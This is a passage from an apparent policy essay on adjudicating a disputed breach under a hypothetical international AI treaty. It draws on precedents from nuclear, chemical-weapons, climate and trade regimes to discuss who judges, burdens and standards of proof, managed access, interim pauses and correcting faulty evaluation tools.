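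In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to a clear explanation of how the credit firm had used their data to reach its result. A complicated formula was not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claimed that part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to show that part to a court or data protection authority, which would decide what the customer could see.

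Like the Kadi judgments, these decisions protect individuals, so State A cannot rely on them. But its engineers can use a formula that most phone customers would not understand, so State A should get the technical record as well as a plain explanation.

The reasoning is still useful because State A, like the teachers, needs to be able to recalculate its score. Landau and colleagues recommend that a government system produce the same decision from the same inputs when somebody challenges that decision. To test this, the inspectorate could run the frozen grader over the 27 saved transcripts ten times. If task 41 passed six times and failed four, the inspector would have to explain why it counts as a pass. As in Houston, correcting a faulty grader could change the results of every other model it has marked.

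Like the phone customer, State A should also learn what would have changed the result. The inspector can work this out from the scoring rule without understanding how Model M works inside.

### Five questions for the inspector

State A could send these questions in writing a few days before the debriefing. The answers are invented.

| Question | Inadequate answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you check yourself? | "The inspectorate reviewed the results under its quality procedure." | "I read all 27 passes and none of the failures." |
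| Why does task 41 count as a pass? | "The grader was 98% confident." | "The program Model M repaired gave the right output for 12 new inputs. See lines 310 to 342." |
| Who doubted any of the passes, and what happened then? | "The result reflects the consensus of the team." | "I doubted task 12. My team leader overruled me, and both our notes are in the record." |
| How did you rule out our explanation, that the agents gave Model M too much time? | "The evaluation agent confirmed that it had followed its instructions." | "I compared the times on the outside computer with the limit. Two passes went over it, and without them the total is 25." |
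| What would have stopped you from reporting a breach? | "I considered the evidence as a whole." | "Seven fewer passes. If your eight shortcuts count as failures, the total is 19 and I would not have signed." |

State A cannot check any of the inadequate answers, and none gives it anything specific to dispute, though all of them may be true. Three also leave it unclear whether the inspector did any work.

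The inspector should be allowed to look things up and consult colleagues, as long as the inspector names whoever supplied the information. An agent could help find the right lines in a transcript, but the inspector should read them before citing them. State A should then be able to ask follow-up questions at the debriefing, as the United States did when it questioned Boobis and the other experts directly in the hormones case. To prevent stalling, the treaty could limit the session to two days and to the runs State A has disputed.

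If the inspector has left the job by then or does not remember, another inspector should read the disputed transcripts and sign a new statement, because nobody can vouch for a colleague's reading. If nobody can explain why task 41 is a pass, the inspectorate should stop counting it as one.

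## Deciding the case: who judges, and on what proof

State A has had its rerun and questioned the inspector, and it still denies the breach. If the inspectorate decided the dispute, it would be judging its own work. The treaty therefore has to name someone else to decide and specify how much proof they need.

### Governments as judges

The IAEA's inspectors report to its 35-member Board of Governors, which generally meets five times a year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024). The Board can report a state to the UN simply because the Agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. Under the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, the Board must first hear the state and consider how much assurance the inspections have given.

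According to Carlson (2022) in *IAEA safeguards*, this rule exists because the negotiators thought the Agency was unlikely ever to prove diversion and wanted the Board to be able to act on sufficient suspicion.

Most disputes about safeguards can go to arbitration, but this finding and the Board's response to it cannot. The exclusion saves time, since appointing the three arbitrators alone can take 60 days. But it also prevents arbitrators from reviewing whether the Board had enough evidence. Under the same rule, State A could ask arbitrators what "completes a task" means, but once the Board had made its finding, they could not consider whether Model M had completed 27 tasks.

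Governments also vote for reasons besides the evidence. In 2011, the Board found Syria in breach over a building that Israel had bombed four years earlier. The Agency thought the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The finding passed with the votes of 17 governments, fewer than half the Board's members. Six voted against and 11 abstained. The Board had been more lenient with South Korea in 2004 and Egypt a few years later. Both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities, which the Board considered very serious, but it did not find either state in non-compliance. Carlson blames both failures on poor training and weak regulators, which may justify the leniency. But he also notes that "non-compliance" has no accepted definition, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell leniency from favouritism.

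Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an Executive Council of 41 governments makes two separate decisions. The first is whether to stop a challenge inspection, which it must decide within 12 hours of the request. It can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members, or 31, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. If fewer do, the inspection goes ahead, so the accused state cannot rely on a divided Council to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in this decision.

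The Council makes its second decision after the inspectors' final report. It considers whether there was a breach, whether the request was within the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to ask. If the accuser did, the Council can consider making it pay costs. Both states can take part in this review, and the convention doesn't repeat the rule that excluded them from the first decision. A substantive decision needs the votes of two thirds of all Council members, so 14 members can prevent a finding by staying away.

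A similar check for abuse would help State A if, for example, the inspectorate had tested models from State A's companies ten times as often as anyone else's.

Scher and colleagues would give the power to far fewer governments. The Executive Council in their draft starts with only the United States and China, and all its "proactive" decisions require consensus. The draft's list of definitions does not explain that term. If it covers findings of breach, either country could block a finding against itself, and together they could find any other country in breach. An earlier version, on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, the other ten members are elected, and most decisions need only a majority. The council reports compliance matters to a conference of all the parties,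 where each has one vote.

Scher and colleagues argue that the smaller council is more flexible and better reflects the actual distribution of power. They are probably right that neither country would let 13 others control its AI industry. But the rule would exempt the two countries whose companies build the most advanced models, which is a serious drawback.

Trade law had the same problem before 1995, when a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling because adoption required consensus. The WTO reversed the rule, so members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But the United States later blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now stall by filing an appeal, because there are no judges to hear it. An AI treaty could make this harder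 by keeping judges in office until their successors take over.

### Individuals as judges: the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the emissions of industrialised countries. Teams of experts reviewed each country's emissions data, and an "enforcement branch" of ten people ruled on problems the teams could not resolve. The ten had legal experience and served as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The branch is a close precedent for State A's case because it judged states on technical reports by people who had examined the data.

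Governments had argued over who should sit on the branch. According to Climate Action Network (2021), a network of campaign groups, some industrialised countries wanted a majority of the seats because only they could face enforcement. They lost, and the branch drew its members from all regions. But its decisions required a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the others, so either group could block a finding. Governments whose companies build the strongest AI models will probably ask for a similar safeguard.

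#### Greece

Greece was the first country the branch found in breach. Every industrialised country in the treaty had to maintain a national system for counting its emissions. In 2007, Greece moved the technical work from a contractor to its environment ministry while the experts were reviewing the system. The experts could not meet the new staff and lacked information on how the contractor had passed on its knowledge.

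The case reached the Compliance Committee, the branch's parent body, on 31 December 2007. Greece asked for a hearing and sent a written answer. The branch heard Greece on 4 and 5 March 2008, took advice from invited experts and issued a preliminary finding of breach on 6 March. Greece replied in writing a month later. On 17 April, 108 days after the case arrived, the branch confirmed the finding by eight votes to one. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) records the vote and names the member who voted against.

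The branch accepted that Greece had made progress but was not convinced that the new system would keep working through another change of staff or contractor. Greece had submitted one annual inventory seven months late, and the branch held that submitting the next one on time did not prove that the system met the rules. It suspended Greece from emissions trading and the treaty's other market mechanisms, and gave it three months to produce a plan. Reviewers then visited Greece, met the staff and found the system fully operational. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) restored Greece's rights on 13 November.

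The branch thus treated the original breach and the later repair as separate questions, and State A's judges should too. If the company replaces build 3.2 with a build that passes only 12 tasks, that may be a reason to end any penalty, but it does not show that build 3.2 was within the limit.

Two of the four experts who advised the branch had been on the team that reviewed Greece. The WTO's Appellate Body criticised a very similar arrangement in the hormones case later that year.

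#### Croatia

Croatia's dispute was about law. Its emissions limit depended on how much it had emitted in 1990, when it was part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power stations in other republics. Those stations' emissions did not count as Croatia's, which made its limit very tight. In 2006, the members of the UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol, allowed Croatia to add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 figure of 31.7 million. Croatia also used the higher figure under the protocol, which would have let it emit about 16.6 million tonnes more over the five years to 2012.

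The branch held a hearing and found against Croatia in October 2009. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2009) confirmed the finding that November, with nine members in favor and one abstaining. The branch reasoned that the convention and the protocol had separate decision-making bodies, so permission under one did not apply under the other. Croatia complained that other countries had received flexible treatment without facing such an obstacle. The branch replied that it had no mandate to decide whether the review rules treated countries equally.

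Croatia appealed in January 2010, claiming it had been denied due process. UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010), a document from the UN climate secretariat, contains the rules. The appeal went to the annual conference of the protocol's members, where three quarters of those voting could override the decision and send it back to the branch. Until then the decision stood. Due process was the only ground for an appeal, but much of Croatia's argument was about how to interpret the treaties. Greece might have been unable to appeal at all because, according to UNFCCC (2009), appeals were only for issues relating to a country's 2012 target.

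The conference ran out of time to decide the appeal in 2010, and Croatia withdrew it in August 2011. Croatia later accepted the reviewers' figures, and the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2012) restored Croatia's rights in February 2012, more than two years after the finding.

State A could similarly argue that a trial release to 500 customers is not "deployment", or that the inspectorate allowed another country's model to fail tasks that Model M's grader would have passed. The judges hearing its case should have the power to consider both arguments. An appeal to a conference that meets once a year would come too late, since the company might have replaced Model M twice by then.

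### Choosing a decider for State A

| Decider | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Accused state's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | Governments | Relies on the Agency's report | About five meetings a year, plus special sessions | Yes, if it has a seat |
| OPCW Executive Council | Governments | Relies on the inspectors' report | 12 hours to stop an inspection, no deadline for a ruling | None on stopping the inspection |
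| Council in the draft by Scher and colleagues | Initially the United States and China | Advice from a technical body | No deadline for a ruling | Probably a veto for these two |
| Kyoto enforcement branch | Individuals | Lawyers with expert advisers | 108 days for Greece | None |
| Arbitrators under the IAEA template | One from each side and a joint chair | Depends on who is chosen | Up to 60 days to appoint, then no deadline | None, but it chooses an arbitrator |

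The Kyoto model suits State A's case best, with some changes. A panel of five, drawn by lot from a standing list, could consist of three people who understand AI tests and two lawyers. The draw would exclude citizens of State A and of any state whose government had supplied evidence, as well as anyone who had helped design the tasks. The panel would have 60 days from State A's full answer to rule on the facts and the law. Governments would then decide what to do about a breach, but could reject the ruling only by a three-quarters vote in which State A took no part.

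A panel of individuals has less authority than a council of governments. A powerful state might ignore five experts when it would hesitate to defy 30 governments. It may also refuse to sign a treaty that lets the panel judge it. If the great powers insist on a veto over penalties, the treaty should at least let the panel publish its ruling. Other governments would then know whether the evidence supported the accusation, even if a veto blocked the penalty.

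### Who loses if the evidence is unclear

International courts normally expect whoever alleges a fact to prove it. The inspectorate would therefore have to prove that Model M was over the limit. State A would have to support any claim that the service had malfunctioned on 13 May.

The IAEA rule effectively makes the state bear the risk of uncertainty, because the Board can act when the Agency cannot tell whether material has been diverted. Carlson goes further for undeclared material and thinks the Agency should presume it may be part of a plan for diversion unless the state shows otherwise. That presumption is reasonable when a state has broken a clear duty to declare something. A test score is different, because every score has some uncertainty, including the scores of compliant models.

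For a test of 100 tasks, suppose that each side has to prove its case at the usual 95% level, allowing only for chance:

- If the inspectorate must prove that the model is over 20%, it needs at least 28 passes.
- If the state must prove that the model is not over 20%, it needs 12 passes or fewer.
- With 13 to 27 passes, neither side can prove its case, and whoever has the burden of proof loses.

State A's 27 is just inside that range. The inspectorate would therefore lose if it had the burden of proof, but State A would lose under a rule copied from the IAEA. That rule would also go against a state whose model had passed only 13 tasks, well under the limit. With 400 runs, the uncertain range would shrink to between 65 and 95 passes, or about 16% to 24%. More testing makes the burden of proof matter less, but it would still decide cases inside the range.

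The inspectorate should bear the burden of proving the breach, except on the question of luck if State A deliberately deleted the frozen copy.

### How sure the judges must be

Carlson describes the usual standard in international fact-finding as the "balance of probabilities", which means that the judges must consider the breach more likely than not. The OPCW team that blamed Syria for the attack on Douma used "reasonable grounds to believe". Investigators usually take this to mean that the evidence would convince an objective and ordinarily careful person, which is a lower standard than a criminal court's. The team did not act as a court, but governments have treated its findings as enough to act on. In April 2021, after an earlier finding by the same team, they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the OPCW.

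The International Court of Justice requires stronger proof for the gravest charges. In its 2007 ruling on Bosnia's claim that Serbia was responsible for genocide, it said that charges of exceptional gravity need "fully conclusive" evidence. It found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but that Bosnia had not proved that Serbia itself had committed it. The court did hold Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide, a charge for which it required a high level of certainty, in proportion to the seriousness of the allegation.

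Indirect evidence can be enough to establish a fact with high certainty. In 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines. In 1949, the same court held that Albania's control of its waters did not prove that it knew about the mines. But the court recognised that a state rarely has access to evidence inside another state's territory, so it allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

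Several facts together met this test. Albania had watched the channel closely, and its behaviour before and after the explosions suggested that it knew about the mines. Naval experts appointed by the court visited the coast, made tests and concluded that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to five. It rejected Britain's more serious allegation, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, because the evidence was not certain enough.

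The same approach could apply to State B's claim that the company runs a stronger version of Model M for the army. High electricity use at a military data centre proves little on its own, because other software also uses power. It would mean more if the company's engineers had also visited the site each week and the army had bought a service with the same technical description. The judges would still have to consider whether an ordinary contract for the public version explained all of this evidence just as well.

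For the charge in the notice, the standards lead to different results:

| Standard | Is 27 out of 100 enough? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds | Probably, if State A has found no serious fault | An inspector's reading of all 27 passes |
| Balance of probabilities | Uncertain, because most accusations may be false if breaches are rare | An independent rerun with a similar score |
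| Fully conclusive evidence | No | A high score on a different test too, with no credible fault left unanswered |

Judges can also be fairly confident about each part of a case and still doubt the whole. Suppose they are 80% sure that luck does not explain the result and 60% sure that the grader was right about the disputed passes. If the two questions are unrelated and the finding depends on both, it has only a 48% chance of being correct. That falls short of the balance of probabilities, but judges who considered each question separately would still find a breach. A treaty should therefore require judges to consider the case as a whole.

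The inspectorate should probably be allowed to investigate on reasonable grounds, but a finding of breach should require stronger proof. The balance of probabilities might be enough if the company would only have to withdraw the model. An accusation that State A had secretly built a model to attack other countries is much graver, and should need fully conclusive evidence. The objection is that the most dangerous breaches are the ones states hide best, but governments can take some precautions before the judges are certain.

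### Managed access

State A may have good reasons to refuse what the judges or inspectors ask for. Managed access would let it protect unrelated secrets as long as it answered the concern in another way. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can cover equipment, turn off computers, or limit a chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It can also ask the inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it can admit only some of the inspectors. The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the state provided.

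Under a similar IAEA rule, if unusual circumstances such as a safety problem force a state to limit access, the state and the Agency must promptly arrange another way for the Agency to do its job. Carlson treats a state as refusing to cooperate if it does not make a good-faith effort to find an alternative.

For an AI model, the alternatives might look like this:

| State A will not provide | Possible reason | Alternative |
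|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | A rival could steal them | A rerun inside the company's building, on a computer with no outside connection |
| Full server logs | They contain customers' conversations | Only the entries for the inspectorate's accounts, with an outside check that none are missing |
| Entry to a military data centre | It also holds other secrets | A check of randomly chosen machines |

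Random checks have limits. If the army's version runs on 20 of 200 machines, checking ten at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one of the 20. To stop an engineer from deleting or moving the model before the check, someone would also have to cut the machines' outside connections and block deletions before randomly choosing which machines to check. A working military site may not be able to accept that.

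### What a refusal proves

If State A refuses both the request and every alternative, the judges could draw an adverse inference, that is, conclude that the missing evidence would have hurt State A's case.

The leading trade ruling is *Canada – Aircraft* (1999). Brazil had accused Canada of illegally subsidising exports of regional jets. The WTO panel asked Canada for details of one deal financed by its state-owned export credit agency. Canada refused, objecting among other things that the panel's rules did not protect business secrets well enough. The panel drew no adverse inference, and Brazil appealed.

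The Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to provide the information and that the panel could have drawn an inference from the refusal. It said it might well have drawn that inference itself, but it let the panel's decision stand because panels have discretion in weighing the facts.

The International Court of Justice has been more cautious. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce naval orders, citing secrecy, and the court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events showed. In the genocide case, Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's records, and the court declined to order full copies because Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources.

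Nuclear safeguards treat refusal more seriously. Carlson argues that refusing a special inspection is itself a serious enough breach for a finding of non-compliance. The Board does not have to decide what the state was hiding. An AI treaty could do the same, but it should classify the result as a breach of the duty to cooperate. If the finding were that Model M had exceeded the limit, other governments would believe someone had measured it.

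How strongly a refusal suggests a breach depends on how often innocent states would also refuse. To take invented numbers, suppose the judges initially consider a breach 50% likely, and that 80% of guilty states and 40% of innocent ones would refuse to hand over a model's weights. A refusal then raises the probability of a breach to 67%. If the inspectorate also offers a rerun inside the company's building, perhaps only 8% of innocent states would refuse both options, while the figure for guilty states stays at 80%. A refusal by State A would then raise the probability to 91%. A good alternative therefore helps the inspectorate as well as the state.

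The judges should infer from missing evidence only what that evidence could have shown. If State A withholds the server logs for 13 May, the judges can reject its claim that the service malfunctioned that day, but they cannot conclude that the army has a stronger model. The same rule should apply to the inspectorate. If it cannot produce the records of 35 discarded runs, the judges should be free to infer that Model M got extra tries.

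### When the company refuses

In *Canada – Aircraft*, the missing information belonged to an agency that Canada owned, so the government could have obtained it. State A may have less control over a private company, especially one with its headquarters and engineers abroad.

The company might refuse a rerun because it fears theft, or because it knows that the original result was correct. State A might also encourage the refusal and then claim to be powerless. The judges should therefore ask what State A did after the request. It made a real effort if it ordered the company to cooperate, imposed a fine and asked a court to enforce the order, but not if it only sent a letter asking the company to cooperate.

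A third possibility is that State A has no law under which it can issue such an order. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass laws that apply its bans to people and companies on their territory. An AI treaty should require similar laws that also cover access to models and logs. A state that never passed such a law would be responsible for that failure, even if it could not issue the order by the time the dispute began.

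If the company refuses despite State A's best efforts, the judges could still draw an inference about Model M. Otherwise, companies could defeat any finding by refusing. State A could lose the case because of that inference, since the invented treaty makes it answerable for companies based in its territory. But the judges should state in the ruling that State A cooperated, and should not accuse it of hiding anything.

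This would be harsh on a small state that only hosts a foreign company's servers. The treaty could reduce the unfairness by also requiring the country where the company is headquartered to order the company to cooperate. If that country refused, the judges should hold the refusal against that country, not the host.

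## Acting before the contest is over, and correcting a wrong finding

The strongest objection to a full contest is that serious harm could happen before it ends. State A's full answer is due on 3 July, and the judges then have until 1 September to rule. By then the public will have used build 3.2 for about four months. A thief could copy the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model over a ten-gigabit connection in about 27 minutes. If the inspectorate is right about Model M, criminals could be using it to break into hospitals while experts argue about task 41.

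### Harm, reversibility and time

The strength of the objection depends on how much harm the model could do during the contest, whether that harm or the measure against it is reversible, and whether acting quickly would prevent anything.

If people can reach Model M only through the company's service, the company can switch it off in minutes and switch it back on if State A wins. If anyone can already download the model, a pause achieves much less because people keep the copies they have, so there is less reason to cut the contest short and more reason to warn likely victims. The case for acting first is strongest when the company plans to publish the weights next Friday, because a release can't be undone, whereas a few weeks' delay would lose the company some business.

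International courts handle such cases with interim measures, which preserve the situation until the court can decide. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked the International Court of Justice to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, the next day. Without holding a hearing, the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the court held that such orders are binding. Skipping the hearing did the United States little harm, because Arizona could have carried out the sentence later if Germany had lost.

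More drastic measures need better evidence. On average, acting early does more good than harm if:

chance that the finding is right × harm prevented > chance that it is wrong × harm done by the measure

Suppose that stopping a dangerous model prevents four units of harm. If the accusation is false, a pause does one unit of harm and a trade embargo does six. In the earlier example with 600 models, 31% of accusations were true before any rerun. At that rate, a pause would prevent more harm than it caused on average (0.31 × 4 = 1.24 units, against 0.69 × 1 = 0.69), but an embargo would not (1.24 units, against 0.69 × 6 = 4.14). After an independent rerun, 98% were true, so both would prevent more harm than they caused.

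The calculation becomes dangerous when someone enters a huge number for the harm prevented, such as human extinction, because the formula then seems to justify almost any action on almost any evidence. The calculation should also count the harm a mistaken action could do, since a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could kill millions of people.

### A test borrowed from American benefits law

*Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision, offers a more careful way to decide which procedures must come before a measure and which can wait. Officials had concluded that George Eldridge was no longer disabled and stopped his benefits. He could see their evidence and reply in writing beforehand, but he would get a full hearing only afterwards, and a final decision typically took more than a year.

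The court weighed three factors:

1. the interest at stake for the person affected
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much more procedure would reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. The judges expected few errors because such decisions usually rested on routine medical reports. Eldridge could also recover the missed payments if he won. Justice William Brennan pointed out in his dissent that the family had already lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to creditors, losses that back pay would not have reversed.

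The decision does not bind an inspectorate, but its factors are useful for judging a proposed pause of Model M. A pause would cost the company weeks of income, and its customers would have to stop work. The risk of error is high, because one inspector read the passes and the 95% range includes the limit. A second reading by three people from outside the testing team would take three or four days and could reveal a bad grader. That reading is probably worth waiting for unless an attack is under way. A ten-day rerun can take place during the pause.

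The test's weakness is that its factors have no common unit. A judge who thinks AI could kill everyone will weigh them differently from one who thinks it poses little danger. The treaty should therefore settle most of the answers in advance.

### A ladder of measures

Baker and colleagues suggest how a verifier could respond to ambiguous evidence, starting with requests for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases it could demand that a state turn off some or all of its AI computing clusters. For a disputed test score, the ladder might look like this:

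| Measure | Harm if the finding is wrong | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Inspectors learn secrets they did not need | The notice |
| Pause in deployment | Lost income and interrupted work | The verdicts, the grader's reasons and an outside reading of the passes |
| Publication | Lasting damage to reputation | The evidence listed in the notice, State A's reply and any independent rerun it has requested |
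| Sanctions | Losses for people with no connection to the model | All of this and a ruling by the judges |
| Force | Deaths | A ruling on fully conclusive evidence, a different test and a decision by the UN Security Council |

A pause should cover as little as possible. The company could withdraw build 3.2 and keep older builds online, or limit the new one to customers it has checked. The pause should also end after 14 days unless one of the judges renews it, because an inspectorate with an open-ended pause would have little reason to finish the case. Anthropic's 18-day suspension of two models in June 2026 shows that a company can switch a model off and later restore it, although customers lost access in the meantime.

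Publication comes after a pause because publication is harder to reverse. If hospitals need to repair their software at once, the inspectorate can warn them about the method of attack without announcing that State A has broken the treaty.

Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, to deter a state from hiding one serious violation among many ambiguous ones. But an innocent state with many models risks collecting ambiguous results by chance. A state with eight compliant models, each with an 18% chance of passing a task, could expect two scores over 20 from one round of testing.

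### Why trade sanctions wait

The WTO is much slower to allow penalties. A government must first win a ruling that another has broken the rules, and may not decide this for itself and retaliate. It must then give the loser a reasonable time to comply, usually no more than 15 months, before it can ask the members to authorize retaliation. If the two sides disagree about the amount, arbitrators set it.

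The wait can prevent excessive penalties. In the dispute over hormones in beef, the United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of European trade a year, and in 1999 the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. But the winner normally gets nothing for what it lost before the deadline, so a government that broke the rules can profit from delay. That may be tolerable when the losses fall on beef exporters, but with a dangerous AI model it would be tolerable only if a pause had already stopped most of the harm.

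### Force on "credible evidence"

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow much more before a ruling. Under Article XII, any member may take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that someone is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. These actions can target a state or other actor, whether or not it belongs to the treaty, and include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

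The draft requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, milder steps such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can respond to misuse, for instance by calling for sanctions.

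One reason Scher and colleagues give is that superintelligence could threaten everyone so quickly that countries may have to defend themselves before they are attacked. They also want to deter governments that wrongly expect to benefit from building it. Similar treaties often leave the threat of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues argue that stating it makes the deterrent clearer and lets the treaty limit the use of force. They add that no agreement can stop a country from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

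The last of these arguments is the strongest. Leaving Article XII out would not prevent airstrikes, and the countries launching them would have fewer rules to follow. But a review cannot undo deaths or the destruction of a data centre. The attacker alone judges whether its evidence is credible, and the accused state may learn of that evidence only after the attack. The United States and China could probably veto any criticism of their own attacks. Article XII also relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Lawyers disagree about how far that right covers attacks that have not yet happened.

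A score of 27 out of 100 is not evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, but a frightened government might treat it as evidence. Article XII does not require anyone else to check before that government acts.

Two changes would help without removing the option of force. The draft already requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours once the Council calls for an inspection, so allowing an attack only after a state refuses inspection would add about a day to the Council's own deliberations, although the target could use that day to move its chips. The draft could also require the attacker to file a sealed commitment to its evidence before acting, so that reviewers would know what evidence it had at the time and what it found later.

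### The sequence of June 2025

Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities as a precedent for Article XII. On 12 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement (UN Geneva, 2025). Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three Iranian sites on 22 June.

The order of events does not show that the finding caused the attack. According to PTI's *Operation against Iranian nukes was planned for April 2025 not sudden Netanyahu* (2025), Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that his government approved the operation in November 2024 and initially set it for April 2025. Two unnamed sources in The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* said that Israeli officials had decided by March to strike by June, and one said the reason was that Iran would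 have rebuilt its air defences later in the year. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, links the date to the end of President Trump's 60-day deadline for nuclear talks. Some of these accounts come from people with a reason to present the attack favourably, but they agree that the decision came months before the Board's vote.

The finding may still have made the attack easier to defend. Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran* (2025) argues that the finding provided legal cover. Al Jazeera's *Why Iran conflict has raised new questions about IAEA’s credibility* reports that US Vice President JD Vance cited it on 17 June while making the case for military action.

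The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), was narrower. The Board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities, and that the Agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It put off the report to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States. Ynet News' *IAEA chief, after Iran threat* reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, later said the Agency's findings could not justify military action. An AI inspectorate should state such limits in the finding itself. A sentence such as "We have not established that State A intended to attack anyone" would make a misleading quotation easier to expose, though it would not stop a determined government.

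The attack also made the original questions harder to settle. The Board had said Iran could close the case by explaining the uranium particles at two undeclared places, saying where the missing material or equipment was, and giving inspectors access. After the attack, Iran suspended cooperation and accused the Agency of false reports, according to RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*.

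The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months after the finding. The Agency still could not verify what had happened to Iran's 441 kilograms of nearly weapons-grade uranium (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*, 2026). Iran argued that continuing war made it impossible to reach the bombed sites safely. In November, Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Bombing a data centre could similarly destroy the logs and the frozen copy, the best evidence of whether the accusation was true.

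### When the measuring tool was wrong

A state can lose a fair contest and still turn out to be innocent if someone later finds a mistake in the measuring tool. METR corrected a mistake of this kind in its time horizons on 3 March 2026.

To calculate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR (2026) explains that its formula had included a penalty that made the curves slightly too shallow, so strong models' curves reached 50% at longer tasks than they should have. Removing the penalty's effect cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

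AIgazine reported METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 14.5 hours, and the corrected estimate was just under 12. If a treaty had banned models with horizons above 13 hours, an inspectorate using METR's method would have reported a breach in February and had to withdraw it in March, without anyone repeating a task. It should have hesitated in February anyway, because the original 95% range ran from six hours to nearly 98.

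If the limit had been ten hours, the model would still have been in breach after the correction, but only if the inspectorate counted METR's public tasks. The result is 7 hours and 11 minutes with the private tasks alone, which METR considers a reasonable choice. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the gap between the two results mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the outcome.

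If a correction lowers a score by a fifth, it reverses any finding less than 25% above the limit. With State A's limit of 20%, that means any score below 25%. A score of 27% would fall to 21.6%, still above the limit, but a model with a true pass rate of 21.6% would pass about 86 tasks in a rerun of 400, fewer than the 97 needed to uphold the finding. State A's score is a simple count, so METR's exact mistake could not affect it, but fixing a lenient grader could lower it just as much.

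METR's mistake sometimes made models look less capable than they were. It tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and generally lowered the 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed four times out of five. An inspectorate that relied on 80% horizons might therefore have cleared models that were over its limit. When an inspectorate corrects a tool, it has to recheck the states it cleared as well as those it accused.

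### Rechecking and reopening

The inspectorate can recheck old cases only if it has kept the runs and recorded which version of each tool it used. METR had the runs, so it could recalculate its figures without repeating the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these tests typically take at least one or two weeks per model. METR noted the correction in a dated public log and published a detailed explanation 17 days later. It also looked for other weaknesses in the method, because one clear mistake made others seem more likely.

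An inspectorate with hundreds of old results should first review those for states under a pause or sanctions, then those closest to the limit on either side. If a recalculated score suggests that a cleared model is over the limit, its government should get a new notice and a chance to answer before any finding of breach.

State A should also be able to reopen its own case. The International Court of Justice will revise a judgment only if a decisive fact emerges that neither the court nor the state asking for revision knew at the time. That state must not have been negligent in failing to know the fact, and must apply within six months of discovering it and within ten years of the judgment. The court has turned down every request for revision it has ruled on.

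That is too strict for a finding based on software, because the inspectorate holds most of the evidence and is more likely to discover the mistake. The inspectorate should have to reopen the case whenever it corrects a tool that affected the result. State A could apply to reopen the case when it had new evidence that might bring the total below the pass mark. One judge could quickly reject repetitive applications, so that a guilty state could not prolong the case indefinitely.

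### Withdrawing the finding and lifting the measures

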